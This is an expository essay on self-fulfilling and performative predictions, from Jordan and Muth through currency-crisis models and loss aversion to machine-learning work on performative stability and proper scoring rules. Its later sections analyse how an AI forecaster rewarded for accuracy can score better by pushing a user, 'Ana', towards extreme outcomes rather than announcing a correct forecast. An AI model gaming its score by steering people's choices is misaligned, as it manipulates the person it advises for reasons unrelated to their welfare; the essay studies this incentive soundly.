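Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster already knew how the market worked. A real forecaster relies on data, which may include prices that depend on what the forecaster has told people. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied public predictions in an exchange economy, where people trade goods they already have and produce nothing. The traders are uncertain about something that affects how much they want each good.

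In this setting, a forecaster can at most give the probability of an outcome given the data. A prediction is statistically correct if the announced probabilities match how often each outcome occurs when the data are the same. For example, if the forecaster announces a 70% chance of drought whenever grain costs $50, drought must follow 70% of those times. Jordan found that such a prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

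An invented example shows how this can happen. Next season is equally likely to be dry or wet. One group of traders already knows which, and pushes the price of a good up by $10 if it will be dry. The other group knows only the forecaster's announced probability of a dry season. These traders want less of the good in dry weather, so they push the price down by $10 times that probability. Without either push, the price would be $50. The forecaster can see the price but not the weather.

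No rule for turning prices into forecasts is correct in this example. Suppose the forecaster announces a 50% chance of a dry season whatever the price. The price is then $55 if the season will be dry and $45 if it will be wet. Anyone can tell the weather from the price, so the forecast should be 100% at $55 and 0% at $45. But if the forecaster gives the second group that information, the two groups' effects on the price cancel out. The price is then $50 in both cases and no longer reveals anything about the weather, so the forecast should be 50% again.

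The forecaster can avoid this problem by using less data. If it ignores prices and relies only on the weather records, which show that half of all seasons are dry, it will forecast a 50% chance of a dry season. That forecast is statistically correct, even though the price indicates whether the season will be dry.

The failure in this example depends on the two groups' effects cancelling exactly. If the second group pushed the price down by $11 instead of $10, full information would produce prices of $49 and $50, which a forecaster could tell apart. In *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, Allen and Jordan (1998) review results of this kind. They give a counterexample in which traders who learn from prices can't all have correct expectations, but also describe conditions under which almost any small change to the economy removes such cases. In practice, prices that are nearly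 equal may cause the same problem as equal ones. If the two prices were $49.99 and $50, a forecaster whose data came in whole dollars couldn't tell them apart.

### Muth makes the fixed point an assumption

In 1961 the economist John Muth removed the need for a public forecaster. His paper *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* assumes that, on average, people in a market already expect what the correct economic theory would predict. In the grain market, farmers would expect a price of 40 without anyone telling them, plant for that price, and get it on average. A drought may push the price to 50 one year and a good harvest may lower it to 30 the next, but farmers make no error they could have corrected in advance.

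Muth defended the assumption by arguing that if the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, somebody who knew the theory could make money from it, perhaps by storing grain to sell later or by selling forecasts to the firms. As people did this, market expectations would move towards the theory's prediction. The argument works best where mistakes are expensive and frequent enough for somebody to notice. It gives little reason to think that Ana, who will make this decision once, already has the right expectation about herself.

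As Allen and Jordan explain, Muth acknowledged the 1954 paper but used the idea for a different purpose, to fill in expectations in statistical models of the economy. His own models were simple enough for him to calculate the equilibrium directly, so its existence was not in doubt. Sargent, in *Adaptation of Macro Theory to Rational Expectations*, describes the later movement as imposing a stricter standard of internal consistency. Economists could no longer write a model in which people kept expecting something the model showed to be false.

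Ana's baseline of 0.4 is not a fixed point, so any correct forecast must move her. With rational expectations, the baseline is already a fixed point. If it is the only one, announcing it tells people nothing new. If there are several, we can assume only that people's expectations are correct, not which fixed point they expect, and a public forecast could move them from one correct expectation to another.

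### A currency that can survive or collapse

Maurice Obstfeld's 1996 paper *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* gives a simple example. A government has promised to keep its exchange rate fixed, and does so by selling foreign currency from its reserves to anyone who wants it. Two traders each have 6 units of domestic money, which each can exchange for 6 units of foreign currency. Selling costs a trader 1 unit. If the reserves run out, the government breaks its promise, and foreign currency becomes worth 50% more. A trader who doesn't sell gains and loses nothing.

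| Government's reserves | If one trader sells alone | If both sell | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The seller loses 1 | Each loses 1 | Neither sells |
| 10 | The seller loses 1 | Each gains 1.5 | Neither sells, or both sell |
| 6 | The seller gains 2 | Each gains 0.5 | Both sell |

One trader can't exhaust reserves of 10, but two can. If both sell, each gets 5 units of foreign currency, which gain 2.5 in value, for a profit of 1.5 after the cost of 1. So each trader wants to sell only if the other will. The currency survives if both expect calm and collapses if both expect an attack, so either shared expectation is correct, with the same reserves in both cases.

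We can write this as a reaction function. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces the probability q that each trader will sell. A trader who believes the forecast expects to gain 1.5q − (1 − q) by selling, which is positive when q is above 0.4. Both traders therefore sell if the forecast is above 0.4, and neither sells if it is below. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are correct. So is 0.4, in a weaker sense, because it leaves both traders indifferent and they could sell with that probability.

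The table also shows the limits of self-fulfilling beliefs. The currency survives whatever the forecast when reserves are 20 and falls whatever the forecast when they are 6, so a forecaster has a choice only in the middle case.

Something has to lead the traders to one expectation or the other, but it need not be related to the economy. Economists call an unrelated trigger a sunspot, after *Do Sunspots Matter?*, a 1983 paper by David Cass and Karl Shell. If each trader believes that the other will sell in a month with many sunspots, both are right to sell then. A public forecast could also serve as a sunspot. The forecaster might know nothing about the currency and still be right every time, as long as each trader believes that the other will act on the forecast.

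Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in 1998 that these models exaggerate how often there are several equilibria. In Obstfeld's example, both traders know the reserves exactly, and each knows that the other knows. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, each trader sees the state of the economy with a small private error and has to guess what the others have seen. This uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium. But the result depends on traders having mostly private information. A precise public announcement, such as a prediction from a trusted source, gives them something in common to act on and can bring the other equilibria back.

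### Which equilibrium people would learn

According to McCallum, much economic research by the early 2000s, especially in monetary economics, was about models with several rational expectations solutions. One common way to choose among them was to drop the assumption that people start with correct expectations and ask which solution they would learn. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja developed this approach most fully. Like statisticians, people in their models form estimates from past data, act on them and revise them as new data arrive.

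Suppose farmers in the grain market expect the average of their first guess and every price since. They first expect 50 and get 25, so the next year they expect 37.5. The price is then 43.75, so they next expect 39.6, the average of the three numbers, followed by 39.8 and 39.9. The same market swung between 0 and 100 when the forecaster announced only the latest price. Averaging works because each new price moves the expectation less than the last, so the overshooting dies out.

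Learning by averaging therefore converges under weaker conditions than repeated re-forecasting. Nearby expectations converge to a fixed point if the slope of the reaction function there is below 1, however far below. If the slope is above 1, the outcome is further from the fixed point than the expectation was, on the same side, so even a small revision toward the outcome moves the expectation away from the fixed point.

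This test rejects some fixed points but often leaves more than one. In Ana's case, it rejects 0.5 and leaves 0.2 and 0.8. In the currency example, it rejects 0.4 and leaves calm and collapse. Whether people would learn to expect calm or collapse depends on what they believed at the start.

McCallum (2002), in *Consistent Expectations, Rational Expectations, Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies, and Least-Squares Learnability*, is more optimistic about the linear models that economists often use. McCallum favours the solution that depends on the fewest variables, which excludes sunspots, and argues that people can learn it in any well-formulated linear model. But *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (Michael Woodford, 1990) had shown that in some economies people who learn from experience can come to rely on sunspots. They notice that prices move with a meaningless signal and start acting on it,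 which strengthens the pattern.

Learning also addresses only part of a forecaster's problem, because it suggests where people would end up after many repetitions if the reaction function stayed the same. Ana will live through the five years only once, so she can't average over repetitions. Even where learning points to a single equilibrium, people might prefer a different one.

### When an expectation changes what a person prefers

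*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, describes a person whose expectations affect what they prefer, unlike the farmers and currency traders, who want money whatever they expect. The idea comes from loss aversion, the finding that people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. Whether something feels like a loss depends on what a person compares it with, and Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get.

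Their main example is a woman shopping for shoes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shoes are worth $60 to her and cost $70, and that she knows the price in advance. Her total satisfaction has two parts. The first, consumption utility, is the value of what she ends up with, which is 60 − 70 = −10 if she buys and 0 if she doesn't. The second compares what she ends up with to what she expected, separately for shoes and money. A gain adds its value, and a loss subtracts twice its value.

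| | She buys | She doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to buy | −10 | 70 − 2 × 60 = −50 |
| She expected not to buy | −10 + 60 − 2 × 70 = −90 | 0 |

If the shopper expected to buy the shoes, going home without them feels like a loss, and the $70 she keeps doesn't make up for it, so she prefers to buy. If she expected not to buy them, getting the shoes is a pleasant gain but paying for them is a painful loss, so she prefers to keep her money. Either expectation therefore comes true if she holds it.

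Kőszegi and Rabin call an expectation of this kind a personal equilibrium. It is a plan that a person will want to carry out if they expected to, which makes it a fixed point of their expectations about themselves. With these numbers, buying is a personal equilibrium at any price up to $90, and not buying is one at any price from $40 up, so both are personal equilibria between $40 and $90.

If she is unsure whether she will buy, she weights each comparison by its probability. At $70, she buys if she thought her chance of buying was above about 69%, and doesn't if she thought it was lower. A forecaster she trusts could therefore tell her a few days earlier that she will certainly buy the shoes, or that she certainly won't, and be right either way.

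The evidence that expectations have this effect is mixed. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster reported in 2011 that people given a mug were more likely to turn down a trade for a pen if they had been told beforehand that they probably wouldn't get the chance to swap. In similar experiments published in 2014, Ori Heffetz and John List found little sign that expectations mattered.

To choose among several personal equilibria, Kőszegi and Rabin propose the preferred personal equilibrium, the one that gives the person the highest expected utility. At $70, she gets 0 if she expects not to buy and doesn't, and −10 if she expects to buy and does, so the rule selects not buying. At $50, the figures are 0 and 10, so it selects buying. When she knows the price in advance, the rule selects buying if the shoes cost less than $60 and not buying if they cost more, which is what a shopper without loss aversion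 would do.

Expectations still matter when the price is a surprise. Suppose she was sure that the shoes would cost $30 and planned to buy them, which is her only personal equilibrium at that price. In the shop she finds that the price has gone up to p. Going home would give her 30 − 2 × 60 = −90, and buying would give her 60 − p − 2(p − 30), so she buys if p is below $70. If she had been sure that she wouldn't buy, she would have refused to pay more than $40. The shoes are worth $60 to her in both cases, but her expectation determines whether she prefers them to, say, $55.

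The preferred personal equilibrium assumes that people choose their own expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin reason that a person can make any plan they know they will follow, and so will make the best one. But if the shopper's expectation comes from a forecaster she trusts, the forecaster chooses it for her. A shop that wanted to sell shoes at $70 would prefer the forecast that she will buy them, and that forecast would be accurate.

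The rule also assumes that the results of different expectations can be compared. In the shoe example they can, because the shopper's expectation changes which losses she feels but not how much she likes the shoes, which are worth $60 to her either way. If she expected to buy them and did, she can still see that she would have been better off expecting not to, with a result of 0 instead of −10. But a forecast that led Ana to care more about quiet and less about having friends nearby would change the values used to make the comparison, so the rule would no longer determine which forecast was better for her.

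## From 2020: machine learning on finding a prediction that stays true

The 1954 papers assumed that the forecaster could work out how people would react, and Muth assumed that people already had correct expectations. A company that uses machine learning can't rely on either assumption. Suppose a bank fits a model to its past borrowers and charges more interest to new applicants who look likely to default. The higher rate pushes some of them into default, so next year's data no longer match the model. The bank fits a new model, which changes the rates again.

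In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that started this field, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when this process ends in a model that needs no further correction.

### Stability and optimality

A model here is a rule that turns information about a person into a prediction. θ stands for the numbers that define the rule, such as the weight it gives to income. The distribution map D gives, for each model θ, the data D(θ) that people produce once the model is in use. It is a reaction function for a whole population, and it covers changes in both people's features (the facts the model uses) and their outcomes. For example, some borrowers might close a credit card to look safer.

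A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a case z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ* can then be good in either of two senses:

performatively stable: θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ*)

performatively optimal: θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

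The formulas differ by one asterisk. For stability, every alternative to θ* is evaluated on the data that θ* brought about, while for optimality, each alternative is evaluated on the data it would bring about itself.

In Ana's case the model is a single number p, and the outcome y is 1 if she comes to prefer the country and 0 if she doesn't. A common loss is the squared error, (y − p)². If the chance that y = 1 is q, the average loss is

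q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty in the outcome, which no forecast can remove once q is fixed. The second is the squared error of the forecast. Announcing p sets q to g(p), so the best forecast for the resulting data is g(p), and p is performatively stable exactly when g(p) = p. When the forecast is a single number, this is the same as the 1954 condition.

All three of Ana's fixed points are therefore performatively stable, including 0.5, which is an unstable fixed point. Performative stability requires only that no other prediction does better on the same data. For a fixed point to be stable, the forecast must also return to it after a small disturbance.

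Optimality gives a different answer, because a different announcement changes Ana's uncertainty as well as the miss.

| Announcement | Resulting chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.124 | 0.116 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| 0.96 | 0.876 | 0.116 |

Forecasts of about 0.04 and 0.96 have the lowest risk because they make Ana easier to predict, even though both are wrong by more than eight percentage points.

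This can happen even when influence is weak and only one model is stable. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, with numbers filled in, 70% of one group and 30% of another would have some outcome if the model forecast 50% for everyone. Each percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50% moves the group's actual rate 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model forecasts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The optimal model forecasts about 83% and 17%, but the actual rates are then about 77% and 23%.

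Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can test for stability by refitting the model to the data it already has and checking whether it gets the same model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the company would have to know how every other model would have done on the data that model would have produced. If the AI gave a thousand people in Ana's position a prediction of 0.2, the company could learn from the results that 0.2 was correct, but not that 0.04 would have had a lower risk.

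### When retraining settles down

Repeated retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the last one brought about:

θ(t+1) minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ(t)).

With squared error, retraining in Ana's case is p(t+1) = g(p(t)), the same re-forecasting that led from 0.4 to 0.2. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion.

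- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance r apart, the distributions they bring about are at most εr apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one into the other, counting the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is the least rate at which the loss curves upwards as the model changes. A sharply curved loss pins down the best model, so a small change in the data can't move it far.
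- **Smoothness (β)** limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the model or the data change.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to the stable model by a factor of at least 1,000.

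Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. Suppose the loss is y × θ, where θ is between −1 and 1, and the model's influence is tiny, with y = 0.01θ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so it has no curvature. Whenever y is positive, the best θ is −1, which makes y negative, and then the best θ is 1. Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable.

For squared error, β and γ are both 2 and cancel, so ρ is the steepest slope of the reaction function. Ana's steepest slope is 1.135, at 0.5, so the condition fails, as it must for anyone with three fixed points. Retraining still settles, at 0.2 if it starts below 0.5 and at 0.8 if it starts above.

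The AI could make the theorem apply again by considering only forecasts up to 0.32, where the slope is always below 1. Its forecasts would then be guaranteed to converge to 0.2. If it considered only forecasts from 0.68 up, they would be guaranteed to converge to 0.8, so the choice of range would determine which forecast Ana hears.

Another fix is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss for forecasts far from a chosen value. Suppose the AI adds 0.2(p − 0.4)², which pulls its forecasts towards Ana's baseline. Retraining now converges to 0.322 from every start, but announcing 0.322 leads to 0.306, so the penalty has replaced all three correct forecasts with one that is slightly wrong. Pulling towards 0.6 instead would give 0.678. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that stronger regularisation can eliminate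 the meaningful equilibria in this way.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more encouraging result about regularisation. It assumes that part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. Retraining with suitable regularisation then converges to the direction of this "stable signal", even if the model's influence is far larger than the signal. For a model that weighs many features, the direction is the relative weight on each. If the assumption holds, a model of many people's preferences might learn which facts about them matter apart from its own influence. The direction alone wouldn't determine how far from one half Ana's forecast should be.

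When influence is weak, the choice between a stable forecast and an optimal one also matters less. For a single probability with squared error, a bound in the 2020 paper implies that stable and optimal forecasts are at most ε apart. If a ten-point rise in the announcement never moved the outcome by more than half a point, the two forecasts would be within 0.05 of each other. For Ana the bound is 1.135, which is wider than the range of possible forecasts.

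Suppose two AI assistants each forecast Ana's preference, and her chance of preferring the country rises by 0.6 points for every point that either adds to its forecast. Each would converge if it were the only one retraining. But if both add ten points, her chance rises by twelve, which is more than either forecast rose. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, use a matrix of how strongly each learner affects each of the others to calculate the factor by which the whole network eventually multiplies a disturbance in each round. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single equilibrium. If it is above 1, as in this example, where it is 1.2, convergence is not guaranteed. They also construct cases above 1 where, over a limited period, the total loss grows in proportion to time for any learners that use only their own local information.

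### A method that allows people's reactions to jump

The sensitivity condition rules out jumps, which are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. The actual chance of graduating is higher just below the cutoff than just above it. A downward jump like this can mean that no forecast is correct.

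Perdomo's 2025 paper puts no condition at all on how outcomes react, except that they stay within fixed limits. It does assume that people's features stay the same. The method aims for a property called performative multicalibration. Let x be a person's features, p the forecast they hear and y the outcome. A test is a weight c(x, p), and a predictor passes it if

the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero

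on the data the predictor brings about. If c is always 1, the test asks only whether the average forecast equals the average outcome, as in 1954. If c is 1 for parents and 0 for everyone else, it asks the same question about parents. A multicalibrated predictor passes every test in some chosen collection. The AI that told two thousand people they each had a 60% chance would pass the 1954 test, but score 0.15 on a test that counts only the half whose true figure was 90%.

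Perdomo finds such a predictor through a game that looks harder than the original problem. In each round, the forecaster commits to a forecasting rule, and an opponent who can see the rule then picks a person and an outcome. The forecaster has to keep the running total of c(x, p)(y − p) small for every test c, whatever the opponent picks.

K29, a 2005 algorithm by Vovk and colleagues, can do this. Before each forecast, it adds up its past errors, y − p, giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one. The resemblance depends partly on the candidate forecast, so the total changes with that forecast. If the total is zero or more at a forecast of 1, K29 outputs 1. If the total is zero or less at a forecast of 0, it outputs 0. Otherwise the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and K29 searches for a forecast in between where the total is zero.

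The 1954 proof for a single price uses the same argument, but its continuous function describes how people react, and nobody could guarantee that it was continuous. In this case the function comes from the algorithm's own measure of resemblance, which the designer can make continuous, so the argument works even if people's reactions change abruptly.

At the forecast K29 picks, the opponent can't add to the errors that have already built up. After T rounds the total is therefore at most of the order of √T, and the average error is of the order of 1/√T. To turn this into a predictor for real people, Perdomo replaces the opponent with the population:

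1. Draw a person at random, announce the current rule's forecast and record the outcome.
2. Update the rule and repeat, until n people have heard a forecast. Keep every rule used along the way.
3. For each new person, pick one of the n past rules at random and announce its forecast.

The guarantee holds against every opponent, so it holds against people who react to forecasts. The random choice in step 3 exposes new people to the same mix of rules as the first n, so the errors on them also average out, apart from sampling error.

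The final error on each test is on the order of 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many people. No method can improve on this rate in general, because even estimating a coin's bias from n tosses involves an error of that size. With ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's cautious bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 only after about 61,000 people, though the actual error may be much smaller.

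The bigger obstacle in Ana's case is that the algorithm needs each person's outcome before it makes the next forecast. That works for a platform that sees within seconds whether a visitor clicked on a video, but not for a forecaster who has to wait five years to find out what each person wants.

### What randomising achieves for contrary Ana

Contrary Ana has a 0.9 chance of preferring the country if the AI announces a forecast below 0.5, and a 0.1 chance otherwise, so no single forecast is correct for her. Suppose the AI instead tosses a coin for each person like her and announces either 0.49 or 0.51. Half of these people have a 0.9 chance of preferring the country and half have a 0.1 chance, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5.

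The AI now passes the 1954 test exactly. A test that weights each case by its forecast gives −0.004, and the AI can bring this arbitrarily close to zero by choosing two numbers nearer to 0.5.

But everyone who hears 0.49 has a 90% chance of preferring the country, so the coin makes the AI right about the population but wrong by 0.41 about each person who asks. A test that counts only forecasts below 0.5 gives 0.205, and it stays at about 0.2 however close the two forecasts are. Perdomo's informal summary of the negative result described below mentions all bounded tests, but the formal results cover only tests that change continuously with the forecast. They don't cover this test, because it jumps at 0.5.

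Randomising achieves approximate performative stability. Perdomo proves that a predictor is approximately stable if it passes certain tests, including one for each rival model. When the AI randomises between 0.49 and 0.51, its average loss is 0.258, while the best fixed rival on the same data has a loss of 0.25. With 0.499 and 0.501, the AI's loss falls to 0.251. For contrary Ana, a loss of 0.251 is also close to optimal, since no fixed announcement has a performative risk below 0.25.

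All this assumes that she reacts only to the number she hears. If she learned that a coin flip had determined it, she might react differently.

### Passing the tests with the worst possible score

Perdomo also constructs a case in which randomising around 0.5 has almost the opposite result. The reaction function is

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5.

No announcement is exactly correct, but every one is within one percentage point. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 0.5 and 0.501. The resulting chances are 0.51 and 0.491. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5005, so the forecaster passes the 1954 test. On any other test, the error is 0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.501)). If c is continuous, this shrinks to zero as the second number approaches 0.5.

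The forecaster can therefore pass every continuous test to any desired accuracy, but its average loss is about 0.25, the same as for someone who says "50%" before every toss of a fair coin. If it had announced 0 to everyone, the outcome would have occurred 1% of the time, for a performative risk of 0.01. Announcing 1 to everyone would have given the same risk.

According to Perdomo, the highest performative risk any predictor could have here is 0.25. The exact maximum is 0.2501, for announcements of 0.49 and 0.51, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic had shown in 2021 that a stable model can have the highest risk. The 2025 result shows that this can happen even when the model passes calibration tests.

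The squared error has two terms, one from the miss and one from the uncertainty of the outcome. Every fixed announcement misses by exactly 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the loss. Nearly all the difference between 0.25 and 0.01 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. Announcing 0 gets the forecaster no closer to the truth than announcing 0.5, but it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Ana's original curve gives the same result without a coin or a jump. If the AI announces 0.5 to everyone in her position, half of them come to prefer the country. The forecast is exactly correct and passes every test, even tests that jump. It also has the highest performative risk of any single announcement, as the table of her risks shows.

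Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts aren't enough and that a good predictor has to steer outcomes. That seems reasonable for a school that wants its pupils to graduate. But under squared error, a predictor scores just as well when pupils are certain to drop out as when they are certain to graduate. Perdomo notes that a designer can choose a loss that directly rewards the desired outcome. The school can do this because it knows which outcome it wants, but Ana is asking which outcome she will want.

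### The cost of finding a stable prediction

Finding a single stable model, with no random choice, may be very hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when ρ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

Their construction starts with any hard fixed-point problem T and blends it with a population that does whatever the forecaster announces:

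g(p) = (1 − λ)p + λT(p).

Here p stands for a whole list of forecasts. The blend has the same fixed points as the hard problem, because g(p) = p exactly when T(p) = p. Making λ small brings ρ close to 1, but it also multiplies every miss by λ, so the search stays hard only if the forecaster demands correspondingly greater accuracy. For a forecaster who accepts larger errors, an efficient algorithm exists that works when ρ is extremely close to 1.

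The problem is hard even with squared error and linear reactions. The wheat and barley forecaster could solve two equations, but that works only if neither forecast is at a limit of its range. With a thousand forecasts, each of which might be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, there are 3^1000 combinations. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If a forecaster can learn only by trying a model and seeing what retraining would replace it with, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

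None of this is a problem when the AI forecasts one number for Ana, but it could be if the AI forecast thousands of her preferences together and each forecast affected the others.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by randomising across models. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a company keeps every model such an algorithm produces and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable. The standard algorithms work only if the loss is convex, but the result holds however people react, even if their features change too.

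One such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. The table compares the two methods for contrary Ana, assuming that many people like her hear each forecast.

| Round | Retraining on the latest outcome | Retraining on all outcomes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.367 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
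| 8 | 0.9 | 0.443 |

The forecasts in the last column approach 0.5, as they approached 40 when farmers averaged past prices. Only the mixture is stable, and each announcement is still badly wrong for the people who hear it.

This approach takes many rounds. For a single probability with squared error, Farina and Perdomo's bound guarantees after about 770 rounds that no fixed alternative beats the mixture by more than 0.01. In many organisations, rounds are scarcer than data. A social media platform, for example, may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

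Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, ask how few model releases are enough to reach stability. Their algorithm releases a model, uses people's responses to measure which way the loss slopes, and discards the uphill part of the search space. For d parameters and a tolerance of e, it needs roughly d × log(1/e) releases. They prove that when the tolerance is small, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, the forecaster can replace the final mixture of models with a single model, the mixture's average. Without that condition, sometimes no mixture is exactly stable, so the forecaster may have to settle for approximate stability.

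When there is only one number to find, the method amounts to repeatedly halving the range. For contrary Ana, the AI announces 0.5 and sees 0.1, so it searches lower. It announces 0.25 and sees 0.9, so it searches higher. In the seventh round it announces 0.492 and still sees 0.9. It can then stop searching and announce 0.5 and 0.492 about equally often. Seven rounds are far fewer than 770, but at five years per round they would still take 35 years.

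Ana would be an awkward case for this search. The first announcement would be 0.5, which is a correct forecast but also the one with the highest performative risk. If exactly half the people who heard it came to prefer the country, the search would stop there. In a real sample, the share would probably be slightly above or below half by chance, and that sampling error would decide which forecast everyone in Ana's position eventually heard. If the share were above half, the AI would search higher and, with enough people in each later round, arrive at 0.8. If it were below, the AI would search lower and arrive at 0.2.

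## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will announce

A company that wanted accurate forecasts from Ana's AI would probably score each forecast against what happened and train the AI to earn better scores, without setting out to find a fixed point. Researchers already judge language models' forecasts this way. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers only systems whose predictions can be checked against outcomes with an explicit scoring rule.

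A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed one of the best-known rules, for weather forecasts. If y is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier loss of a forecast probability of rain p is the squared error, (y − p)².

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and announces a probability p. If the loss is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the expected loss is 0.24 + (0.4 − p)², which is lowest when p is 0.4. A scoring rule is proper if, like this one, it lets forecasters expect to do best by announcing what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules aren't proper. If the loss were the plain distance, the expected loss would be 0.4(1 − p) + 0.6p, or 0.4 + 0.2p, and the forecaster would do best by announcing 0.

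The guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, which weather forecasters can take for granted. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most research on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

### Two ways to earn a better score

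When the outcome depends on the forecast, the expected Brier loss is the performative risk, which is again the squared miss plus the uncertainty of the outcome:

(g(p) − p)² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

Ana's AI can reduce both terms, while a weather forecaster can reduce only the miss. The AI therefore scores best with forecasts of about 0.04 and 0.96. The table shows how the two terms change as the forecast falls from the correct 0.2 to 0.

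| Announcement | Resulting chance | Squared miss | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.12 | 0.151 | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.129 |
| 0.04 | 0.124 | 0.007 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.106 | 0.120 |

The first small exaggeration adds very little error. If the AI lowers its forecast from 0.2 to 0.19, Ana's chance of preferring the country falls to about 0.193. The squared miss is only 0.000008, while the uncertainty falls by 0.0043, more than 500 times as much. Each further step adds more to the squared miss and reduces the uncertainty less, until the two changes balance at a forecast of about 0.04.

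For Ana's curve, the expected loss simplifies to 0.25 − 1.27d² + 3d⁴, where d is the distance between the announcement and one half. The loss depends only on d, so announcing 0.96 gives the same expected loss as announcing 0.04, even though about 88% of people in Ana's position come to prefer the country after hearing 0.96 and only 12% do after hearing 0.04.

So a reward for accuracy gives the AI a reason to push Ana hard, but no reason to prefer either direction. The direction will depend on something irrelevant to her welfare, such as a rounding error or a slight asymmetry in how she reacts. If country lovers were a little more settled in their preference than city lovers, the AI would score best by steering Ana to the country, whether or not she would be happier there.

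The company could easily detect the exaggeration by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If the AI told a thousand people in Ana's position that they had a 4% chance of preferring the country, about 124 of them would end up preferring it, instead of 40. But forecasts of 20% and 80% would both pass this check, so it can't reveal a forecaster that steers people by choosing between correct forecasts.

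The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text. The loss is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is infinite if something happens that the forecaster called impossible. Under this rule, the AI would do best by announcing about 0.076, which leads to a chance of 0.133, or, by symmetry, 0.924.

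### Why the best announcement is almost never correct

Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson studied the general version of this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so an honest report is a fixed point.

They first prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report is best when forecasts have no influence) can, like the squared error, reward a wrong forecast even when exactly one forecast is correct. To see why, suppose people do whatever the forecaster announces, so g(p) = p. Every forecast is then correct, but their scores differ. Under the Brier loss, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has a loss of 0.

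Now add a slight pull towards 0.7, so that g(p) = 0.7 + 0.95(p − 0.7). Only 0.7 remains a correct forecast. But announcing 1 leads to a chance of 0.985 and a loss of 0.015, so the forecaster still does far better by announcing 1 than 0.7. That announcement misses by only 1.5 percentage points, even though it is 30 points away from the only correct forecast and moves people a long way.

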